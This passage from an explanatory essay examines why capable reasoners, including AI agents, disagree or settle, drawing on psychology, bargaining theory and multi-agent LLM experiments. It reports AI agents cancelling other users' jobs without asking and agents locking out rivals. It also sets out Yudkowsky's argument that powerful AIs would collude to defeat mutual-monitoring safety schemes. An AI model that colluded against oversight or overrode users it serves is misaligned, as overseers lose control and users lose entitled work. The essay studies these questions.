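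Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original issue, the less numerate half did 19 points better when the answer suited them, and the more numerate half only 2 points better. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between the halves could have been chance. Only the taxation result resembled the original, and it could also have been chance.

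Two British studies with a different design also found no sign that more numerate people were more biased. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, tested 556 people and then another 1,198. Each person saw two invented studies of rules to cut carbon emissions, one showing that the rules worked and the other that they backfired. Participants interpreted the data in line with their existing views of such rules, and numeracy made no difference to how strongly they did so. But more numerate people were better at noticing that the two invented studies had opposite results.

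Even where ability does seem to magnify bias on such tasks, something other than loyalty may be responsible. People's politics usually go with specific beliefs, so a table that contradicts a conservative's party also contradicts much of what that conservative has read about guns. It is reasonable to doubt a surprising result, and people do so on subjects unrelated to politics. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, add that people can judge evidence harshly and still be moved by it. They cite a 1987 experiment in which women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. The women rated the research as weaker than other readers did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

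Tappin and colleagues therefore measured how far people changed their minds and compared this with what Bayes' rule required. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans gave the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. Half of the statements favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. After each statement the screen showed "true" or "false", and participants knew this would be right two times in three. Later they gave their probabilities again. Someone who began at 50% and saw "true" should have moved to 67%, and someone who began at 80% should have moved to 89%.

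The participants also took a test of analytic thinking, in which each question had a tempting wrong answer. One such question asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. (The answer is second.) People who did well on the test ended closer to the probabilities that Bayes' rule required, and showed little sign of leaning further towards their own party. However, a word on a screen that is right two times in three is much simpler than a political argument, and contains no reasoning for a skilled debater to criticize.

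In a paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, Gordon Pennycook, Bence Bago and Jonathon McPhetres reported surprisingly little disagreement between political parties on a range of controversial scientific questions. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to accept the scientific consensus, and there was only weak evidence that reasoning ability widened the gap between the parties. Basic knowledge of science was the most consistent predictor of what people believed about science.

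Partisan bias in reading evidence is real, since it appears in nearly all of these experiments, including the ones that contradict Kahan. It may depend on how hard the evidence is to read. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) found that the bias dropped significantly when participants were given a simplified version of the problem. The claim that ability magnifies this bias has much weaker support. It rests mainly on the original experiment and a few studies like it, and the largest and most representative test contradicts it.

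But American surveys still find the pattern that made Kahan's claim attractive. On climate change, fracking and some other politically charged questions, the best educated and most scientifically literate partisans are the furthest apart, as Tappin and colleagues acknowledge. If those people don't distort new evidence more than others do, something else must be keeping them apart. They may follow politics more closely and hear more of what their own side says. They may also have learned to interpret the same evidence differently.

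### Polarisation without bias

The flood advisers who disagreed about the jammed sluice gate moved further apart, though neither made a mistake. Unbiased people can even start from the same estimate and move in opposite directions. Suppose the company that hopes to build the city's flood barrier publishes an engineering report concluding that the design is sound. Before seeing the report, two councillors each give the design a 50% chance of being sound. The first thinks the company would publish such a report with probability 0.9 if the design is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. The second trusts the company less, and thinks it would be unlikely to bother with a report on a sound design but might well commission a reassuring one if it had doubts. This councillor therefore puts the probability at 0.3 if the design is sound and 0.6 if it isn't.

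By Bayes' rule, the first councillor's new estimate is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

The second councillor's is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.45, or about 33%.

They agreed before reading the report and are now 49 points apart.

In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the two disagree only about whether a claim is true, and agree on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, the evidence must move them in the same direction. To move in opposite directions, they must also disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

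In the flood example, that could be the company's character. Suppose both councillors agree on how companies behave. A candid company publishes a favourable report 97.5% of the time if its design is sound and 15% of the time if it isn't. A company that cares mostly about its image publishes one 22.5% of the time if the design is sound and 65% of the time if it isn't. The first councillor is 90% sure this company is candid, and the second is 90% sure it isn't. Weighting the two kinds of company by these beliefs gives the probabilities used above, 0.9 and 0.2 for the first councillor and 0.3 and 0.6 for the second.

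An audit of the company would settle this dispute much better than more of its engineering reports. If the audit showed that the company was candid, both councillors would put the chance of a sound design at about 87%. But they might not need an audit. If they differ about the company only because they have had different dealings with it, and would otherwise have trusted it equally, they have a common prior in Aumann's sense. Telling each other their estimates, 82% and 33%, should then start to move them back towards agreement. If that isn't why they differ, his theorem doesn't apply.

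Jern and colleagues applied their analysis to earlier experiments that other psychologists had treated as proof of irrationality, and argued that some of the polarisation could be reasonable. They also ran an experiment in which people tended to change their minds in the directions the analysis predicted. A widening gap between real partisans is therefore not enough to show that they are biased. They may still be, because someone who distrusts every source that disagrees with them can produce the same pattern, and that distrust may itself be motivated.

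Greater capability could make this kind of polarisation more common. A naive reader takes the company's report at face value, while a more sophisticated one asks why the company published it, and two sophisticated readers can reach different answers. Sophisticated readers would also be better at thinking of the audit.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further in *Rational Polarization* (2023), arguing that reasonable people can sometimes predict which way their opinions will drift. This conflicts with the principle behind Aaronson's random walk, that a perfect reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. Dorst argues that real people can make such predictions because they are often unsure what their evidence supports.

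One of Dorst's examples is a word puzzle. An experimenter tosses a coin out of sight, then shows you a string of letters and gaps. If the coin landed heads, the string can be completed to make a word, and if it landed tails, it can't. Suppose you find the word half the time when there is one. If you find it, you know the coin landed heads. If you don't, your estimate of the chance of heads falls from 50% to 33% by Bayes' rule. You will find a word on a quarter of all tosses, so your average estimate is a quarter of 100% plus three quarters of 33%, which is 50%, the same as before you saw the string.

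But people who have stared at the letters without success often can't tell whether they are missing something. Dorst argues that it can be reasonable for them to lower their estimate by less, say to 40%. The average estimate for heads is then 55%, although the coin is fair. A second group, playing with the rule reversed so that tails gives a real word, will average 45%. Dorst ran an experiment of this kind, and the two groups' estimates diverged as predicted. Their estimates can still be more accurate on average than if they had ignored the letters and stayed at 50%, so trying the puzzle is not a mistake.

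Political evidence may work similarly. People tend to look for flaws in studies that contradict their views. Finding a flaw gives them a clear reason to discount the study, but finding none is ambiguous, because they may have missed one. Two honest people who closely examine different studies could therefore disagree more and more for years.

A strict Bayesian would call stopping at 40% a small error, since someone who knew exactly how often they miss words would go down to 33%. If so, better self-knowledge should reduce the drift, and a more capable reasoner might have more self-knowledge. On Dorst's view, though, some uncertainty about one's own judgement is unavoidable, and the drift can affect able people too.

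### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

Participants in most of these experiments spent only a few minutes on a problem new to them. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which able people spent weeks or months on the same dispute.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.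 For a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%.

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, observe that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. They suggest it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the correct answer. They found some support for this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, where events would soon show who was right. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

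If one group had a better track record, the other might have had a reason to defer to it. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had an answer, and the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. That counts against the superforecasters, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the progress will be.

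The second project, which focused on AI, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

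The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median forecasts before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's forecasts began 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 170 times as high. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

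In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues considered four explanations for the participants' disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

They also asked whether the two groups expected different things in the near future. If so, the disagreement would shrink as those things happened or failed to happen. The participants spent much of their time looking for what the organisers called cruxes, near-term questions on which the groups expected different answers. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical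 pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long run, had more support. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause something terrible, such as extinction, a halving of the population or misery for most people, which suggests that much of their dispute was about timing.

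The organisers found a more basic difference in outlook behind the timing. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent animals, such as the large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. Much like the councillors' opinions of the company, these differences determine how each person interprets new evidence, so two people can share a great deal of evidence without coming much closer to agreement.

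This explanation differs from the one Karger and colleagues propose for the tournament, the search for confirming evidence, though both could be true. Neither project shows that intelligence caused or worsened the disagreement. Neither had a comparison group of less able people, and the organisers of the second project chose participants because they disagreed strongly. But the projects do count against the hope that ability, effort and understanding the other side are enough to produce agreement within a few months.

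Adversarial collaborations go better when the opponents can run an experiment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. The projects rarely produced a clear winner, but the scholars often came away with a better understanding of the problem. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar learned when a rival's intuition held and when their own did. The survey reached only people who had finished a collaboration, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

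The participants in the AI project couldn't test their forecasts for 2100 by experiment, so they had to rely more on each other's judgement, which they were willing to do only selectively. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had emerged. Aumann's theorem rests on the same idea, that another person's opinion is evidence, but the participants had hardly changed their views after eight weeks with capable people who disagreed with them.

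## The case that capable agents will settle without agreeing

People who can't persuade each other still make deals. The flood adviser who puts the danger at 60% should give the river a 6.8% chance of topping the quay next year, while the sceptic, at 20%, should give it 3.6%. A contract that pays a million euros if the quay floods is worth 68,000 to the first adviser's client, and the second adviser's client would expect to pay out 36,000 on it. If the second client sells it to the first for 50,000, both expect to gain. They can make this deal only because the advisers' estimates differ, and neither adviser has to change theirs.

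Perfect reasoners with a common prior would not make this bet, but a settlement requires much less than agreement. Each party has to prefer the deal to no deal and expect the other to keep it. Parties can even trade across moral differences, with each conceding the points it cares less about. On the third view, greater intelligence mainly helps agents find such deals and make them last.

### Whether much smarter agents would find a way

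Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects agents far more intelligent than people to cooperate with one another. He was responding to the idea of keeping powerful AIs safe by having them check each other's work. Yudkowsky considers it hubris for people to think they could stop twenty such AIs from cooperating if all of them would do better that way than by informing on each other. People might not foresee how the AIs would do it, but he sketches one method, in which each AI works out the range of minds it could be dealing with and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return. People could not join the pact because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough.

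The AIs would not need similar goals to settle. Two AIs that each want to control everything would both rather toss a coin than destroy each other, since an even chance of control is better than none. Some deal would help both unless one wanted the exact opposite of what the other wanted.

Yudkowsky concedes that he has no proof. He accepts that some possible set of twenty AIs would include a defector and that weaker AIs might well fail to cooperate. Critics want stronger support than a general claim about clever beings, because fear of collusion has led researchers to dismiss otherwise promising safety methods.

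Other sceptics question why AIs should coordinate any better than people do. In theory, AIs could coordinate by merging their goals or reading each other's code, but today's models have no written list of goals to merge, and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Similar training might help AIs understand each other, but people are also much alike, and they still fight wars. There is no evidence yet that AIs coordinate better than people would in the same position. Yudkowsky would predict truces like those among Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents, but those agents were all copies of one model.

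### When a deal exists

Intelligence would help most if bargaining failed because the parties were stupid. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why it might fail even between rational leaders. Wars are costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division they expect the war to produce. He points out that the same puzzle arises when people go to court.

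Suppose the riverside owners and the taxpayers on the hill both claim a state flood grant of 100 million euros. A court would give all of it to one side, and the case would cost each side 10 million. If both sides put the owners' chance of winning at 55%, the owners expect to end up with 55 − 10 = 45 million from a lawsuit, and the taxpayers with 45 − 10 = 35 million. Any split that gives the owners between 45 and 65 million leaves neither side worse off than going to court. The range is 20 million wide because the two sides together save 20 million in legal costs by settling.

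Now suppose both sides are optimistic. The owners put their chance at 70% and so demand at least 60 million. The taxpayers put their own chance at 60% and demand at least 50 million. The demands add up to 110 million, so no deal can satisfy both.

But the two sides don't have to agree exactly. If the owners put their chance of winning at 60% and the taxpayers put theirs at 50%, they demand 50 and 40 million, which leaves 10 million to spare. They can settle as long as their estimates add up to no more than 120%. If the lawsuit cost each side 20 million instead of 10, even the optimists at 70% and 60% could settle. So the more a lawsuit costs, the easier it is to settle without agreeing. This could matter if capable AI lawyers made lawsuits cheap. At 2 million a side, the limit would fall to 104%.

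### Why the sides don't just compare notes

Fearon considers three reasons why two sides might disagree about their chances in a war. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric. Analysts may reach different conclusions because war is too complex for them to work out. Each side may also know something the other does not. More intelligence could plausibly reduce the first two problems. If Harsanyi's argument for a common prior is right, only the third can make fully rational leaders disagree.

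Fearon argues that each side's wish for a good deal gives it a reason to lie, even when sharing secrets could bring both sides to the same estimate and avoid a fight. A weak side would like to seem strong to win concessions. A strong side may have to hide the source of its strength, because revealing it would destroy the advantage.

Fearon's example of the second case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Historians mostly agree that the Japanese government would have compromised if the Russians had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army.

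Fights can also break out between sides that agree about who would win. Say the owners and the taxpayers both give the owners a 55% chance of winning, but the owners don't know whether a long case would cost the taxpayers 10 million or 30 million. The taxpayers would let the owners have up to 65 million if the cost is 10 million, and up to 85 million if it is 30 million. If the owners demand 65 million, they are sure to get it. If they demand 85 million, they get it only when the taxpayers' cost is high, and otherwise end up in court with an expected 45 million. Owners who think the high cost is 60% likely expect 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 45 = 69 million from the larger demand, so they will make it and accept a 40% risk of a lawsuit that both sides would rather avoid.

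The taxpayers could say that their costs are low, but they would say so even if it were false, so the owners learn nothing. To be believed, they must do something that a side with high costs would avoid, such as paying for an expensive legal team in advance. States do this by mobilising troops, which can make war more likely. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but German leaders had expected Russian bluster and largely ignored such warnings.

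More capable agents might be better at detecting bluffs, but their opponents might also be better at bluffing. Experiments with language models give mixed results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines supply-chain bargaining in which one side has private information, and says that perfectly rational agents would reach a deal within two rounds whenever both could gain. In its experiments, more capable models realised more of the possible gains and were less likely to accept contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

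However, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that models often fail to use what they know about the other side. Agents told the other party's priorities formed early beliefs about them and acted on those beliefs, but did not reliably get anything in return. Making the agents fill in a template of what they would give and ask for did not help. Their beliefs were good enough for a better deal, but they lacked the ability to trade concessions over several turns.

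### Failures that shared beliefs do not cure

Even if the two sides have no secrets and agree on every probability, they may fail to settle if one cannot make a promise that the other believes. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

Suppose the state will pay the flood grant next year, and a change in the law will by then have cut the owners' chance in court from 55% to 20%. The taxpayers offer the owners half the grant, which both sides would prefer to a lawsuit. But if nothing binds the taxpayers, they can reopen the bargain next year, when the owners could get at most 30 million. Suing now is worth 45 million to the owners, so they sue. In a real city, the two sides would sign a contract that a court would enforce. Countries have no court above them, and Fearon argues that this is why a declining power may attack a rising one. The rising power would promise good treatment if anyone could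 hold it to the promise, so the shift in power alone doesn't explain the war.

The pact among twenty AIs has the same weak point. One objection to Yudkowsky is that the pact would last only until one member became strong enough to overpower the rest. Knowing this, the others might strike first, much as some of the Mythos-class agents locked out their rivals before negotiating. Defenders of the pact reply that AIs could make commitments people can't, for example by jointly building a successor whose goals are a compromise between theirs. Each would then have to check that the successor had those goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

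Some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War, though in principle the candidates could have taken turns. He doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

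Powell (2006) goes further and argues that the problem of indivisible goods is really one of commitment. If the court could award the flood grant only as a whole and neither side could pay the other, they could still draw lots, with a 55% chance for the owners. The draw would be worth 55 and 45 million to the two sides, more than the 45 and 35 million they expect from suing. But whoever lost the draw would have nothing and would do better to sue. The lottery therefore works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result.

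Agents may also disagree about what a fair bargain is. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, imagine two companies that train their agents separately and then let them meet. Each agent chooses B or S without knowing the other's choice, and the table gives the payoff to the first agent and then to the second:

| | Second chooses B | Second chooses S |
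|---|---|---|
| First chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents want to make the same choice. If fairness means the largest total, they should both choose B, for a total of 5. If it means doing the best for whoever gets least, they should both choose S, where the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. Under a third rule, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, they should decide by tossing a coin that both can see. If one agent is trained on the first rule and the other on the second, they will choose B and S, and both will get nothing. This happens even though each follows a reasonable principle and, in this game, knows the other's payoffs exactly.

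Stastny and colleagues propose training agents that can follow more than one rule of fairness. In their experiments this made cooperation much more common, but it didn't remove the problem. An agent that accepts other agents' rules is open to exploitation by one that insists on whichever rule suits it, while a stubborn agent will sometimes get nothing. The Rust agent found a way to exploit this kind of flexibility when it looked for a speed test that seemed neutral but that it would probably win.

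### Coalitions that hold together

With three or more agents, some can settle at the expense of the others, and the settlement may not last. Suppose three agents divide 100 by majority vote. Ann and Ben agree to take 50 each. Cleo, who has nothing, offers Ben 60 and keeps 40. Ann, who now has nothing, offers Cleo 50 and keeps 50. Some pair can overturn any division, even an equal one, because at least one agent always has a share that the other two can vote to split between themselves.

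Greater intelligence doesn't help here and might only let the agents find the next betrayal sooner. Such a cycle usually stops because of an outside rule, such as a deadline or a limit on who may propose, or because a member doesn't want to become known for breaking deals.

Game theorists call a set of groups Nash-stable if no single agent would rather work alone or move to another group, whether or not that group would accept the agent. The set is core-stable if no agents could leave together and all do better. The division by majority vote is not core-stable, because two agents together can overturn it, though one alone cannot.

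*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether language models reach Nash-stable groups. The experiment used six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each episode, the agents received a question that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. Each agent saw the current groups and decided whether to stay or move, with one agent moving per round. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds, in which case it counted as unstable.

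The experiment ran 400 episodes for each of six methods. Episodes ended in stable groups 28.3% of the time with random assignment, 41.8% when agents simply stated a preference, 58.4% when they reasoned step by step, and 73.2% when they followed a checklist covering each group's skills, gaps and coordination costs. With the checklist, all-Claude groups were stable 81.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for all-Llama groups.

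Guo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to consistency. Consistency matters because an agent whose preferences keep changing will not stay in one group. Agents that only stated a preference gave the same answer to a repeated question 64% of the time, compared with 86% for those with the checklist.

The rates are weak evidence of whether the agents chose well. In Guo and colleagues' formula for the value of a group, coordination costs are so high that every agent would do best alone. An agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while each member of a larger group gets at most 0.20. But the test of stability was whether the agents said they wanted to move, so a group that consistently misjudged its members' interests would count as stable.

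Inconsistent preferences also cause problems for other ways of settling. Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the standard auctions designed to make honest bidding the best policy fail for language models, because how much a model values something depends on how its prompt is worded.

### Unanimity without a reason

Sometimes agents only need to do the same thing, as when drivers choose a side of the road. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested whether language models can do this in large groups. Each agent started with one of two meaningless labels, such as k or z, with the group split evenly between them. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others with their labels and chose a label for itself. Agents had no memory of earlier steps, and each chose about ten times.

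Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models tested at that size, became unanimous in all 20 runs. Groups running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Groups running Llama 3 70B, a model of middling ability, moved towards unanimity but didn't reach it in the time allowed.

For almost every model, one equation described the agents' choices. If m is the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first label is

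P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, is how strongly an agent tends to follow the majority. Suppose 30 agents have k and 20 have z, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent is equally likely to choose k or z. If β is 0.5, the probability that it chooses k is 55%, which is less than k's present share of 60%, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority tends to grow. The tipping point between shrinking and growing is a β of 1.

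Unanimity takes a stronger force, because a few agents will otherwise keep straying. The force, β, must be about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Beyond a critical group size, it is too weak, and unanimity would take impractically long. The critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. Across models, the critical size rose steeply with scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

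De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with a limit of about 200 for informal human groups, which would mean some models coordinate better than people. But the human limit comes from research on how many relationships a person can maintain, and no people took the label test. Neither label was better, so a group that agreed on one had not discovered anything. The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up.

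Newer models may have no such size limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurement with six models and finds that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 detected even a slight majority however long the list was. GPT-4o still had a limit, but it disappeared when the prompt included a count of each label. This suggests that the weaker models had trouble reading a long list rather than being less willing to coordinate. That explanation isn't certain, because the earlier study found little difference between models in simple counting tasks. The two studies' critical sizes also aren't comparable, because the later study requires only that a majority can sustain itself, not that it becomes unanimous.

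When the options mean something, following the majority can lead a group away from what its members would otherwise choose. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a term for a model's own leaning to the equation. When fifty agents running Gemma 3 27B started evenly split, they always came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 45 of them started out favouring biological sex, virtually every run ended with the group on that side. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group ended up favouring renewables from any starting point. For over 60% of the opinion pairs, as with gender, this model's group could get stuck on the side its members leaned against.

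Agents may also need to do different things, in which case reaching the same conclusion is a handicap. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and often all made the same choice, leaving capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25 with the model Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Sol's groups did worse when all nine agents got the same number than when they got none. Agents running a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

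### Agents that serve different people

Most of these experiments are games with artificial payoffs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied something closer to how people are likely to use agents. In its 77 scenarios, several users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes. Their requests competed, but sensible compromises were available. In some runs, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. In others, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone.

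The separate agents did worse in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator running the same model. For the less capable Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The stronger model's teams did better than the weaker model's, but they trailed their coordinator by more, 34 percentage points compared with 20.

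Larger teams often failed because most agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, sometimes cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but the affected users might not have accepted the result.

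In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the cases the teams missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but nobody booked the patient in time. Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other directly and relied on the shared notes and calendar.

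Simple rules closed most of these gaps. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. With the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead beat teams without one at every size, and leads told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The models were capable enough to settle well, but they needed someone to decide whose job came first. Agents working for rival owners would also have to bargain over who appoints the lead.

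## Does intelligence supply the conditions for agreement?

Agents can settle a dispute without changing their beliefs. Expecting capable agents also to agree in their beliefs assumes that greater capability brings them closer to meeting the conditions of Aumann's theorem. Those conditions are that they share a prior, update correctly by Bayes' rule, and state their estimates honestly enough to make them common knowledge. Capability probably helps with some of these much more than with others.

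### Whether reasoners must share a prior

Thinking harder about the same evidence does not remove a difference in priors. The flood adviser who starts at 60% puts the odds that the river is dangerous at 1.5 to 1, and the sceptic, who starts at 20%, puts them at 0.25 to 1, so the first adviser's odds are six times the sceptic's. A flood is five times as likely on a dangerous river, so observing one multiplies both advisers' odds by five, to 7.5 and 1.25. These odds correspond to the 88% and 56% calculated earlier, and the first adviser's odds are still six times the sceptic's.

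As long as the advisers interpret every piece of evidence the same way, the ratio between their odds stays at six. With enough evidence this difference stops mattering, because odds of 6,000 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 are both close to certainty. More capable advisers might therefore agree sooner by finding more evidence, but not by calculating better from the evidence they already have.

Perhaps rational reasoners should never have had different priors. Hanson (2006) argues for this in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* by asking what a reasoner should think about where its prior came from. He imagines each reasoner before it knew which prior it would get, and calls the probabilities it would have held then its pre-prior. His main requirement is that a reasoner's prior should equal its pre-prior updated on which priors everyone received.

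Suppose the company that built the two flood advisers tossed a coin to decide which would start at 60% and which at 20%. Under Hanson's requirement, the adviser that got 60% must have a pre-prior that gives a 60% chance of danger if the coin falls that way and a 20% chance if it falls the other way, because the adviser would then have started at 20%. The adviser must therefore believe that the coin toss is evidence about the river. If it accepts that the coin has nothing to do with the river, the two figures have to be equal.

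Hanson, like Aaronson, applies the same reasoning to genes. A brother and sister have the same chance of inheriting optimism, whether or not optimism is justified. People can keep different priors only if each believes that their own came from a process more likely to produce accurate beliefs. The argument seems to apply especially well to AI models whose priors differ because of random choices in training, since those choices are much like the coin toss.

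Many economists are not convinced that rationality requires a common prior. Stephen Morris (1995) asks why economists let utilities differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Morris also describes an objection Aumann himself had considered, that apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time.

A reasoner can also reject Hanson's requirement, because every reasoner has to start from some prior and can only judge where that prior came from by using beliefs that depend on it. Even if the two flood advisers accept the requirement, they learn only that something has to change, not whether to settle on 20%, 60% or something in between. Greater capability would probably make reasoners better at tracing where their priors came from, but it might not make them give those priors up.

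### The cost of working out what others know

Reasoners who share a prior still have to work out what other people's opinions imply. Alice and Bob needed several steps to do this, even with only nine possible states to consider. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies the same task in a network of many agents. Each agent has a private clue about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a price will rise. In every round, the agents tell their neighbours which answer they think more likely, then update on what they hear. All the agents are honest and rational, share a prior, and know how the network is connected.

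The first exchange is easy to interpret because each neighbour's answer reveals its clue. Later answers draw on overlapping information, so two neighbours who both say yes may have been persuaded by the same third agent. In that case, their answers should count for less. The obvious way to allow for this is to consider every combination of clues that could have produced the answers so far. With 20 agents and two possible clues each, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 agents about a trillion.

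Hązła and colleagues proved that a fast method for all such networks is very unlikely to exist. By the third round, working out the right answer is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method. Over more rounds it becomes PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out whether the first player in a game of many turns can win whatever the opponent does.

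The proof converts puzzles of this kind into networks of agents. One agent in each network should be almost certain of the puzzle's correct answer, yes or no. Approximating the right opinion is therefore as hard as calculating it exactly.

However, the proof concerns the worst case and uses specially constructed networks. If the clues follow a bell curve and the agents announce their exact beliefs, the calculations are fast. In the difficult cases, greater computing power would help only a little. If every extra agent doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more agents. Hązła and colleagues suggest that this difficulty might partly explain why honest people keep disagreeing. Aaronson's more encouraging results are mainly about two people.

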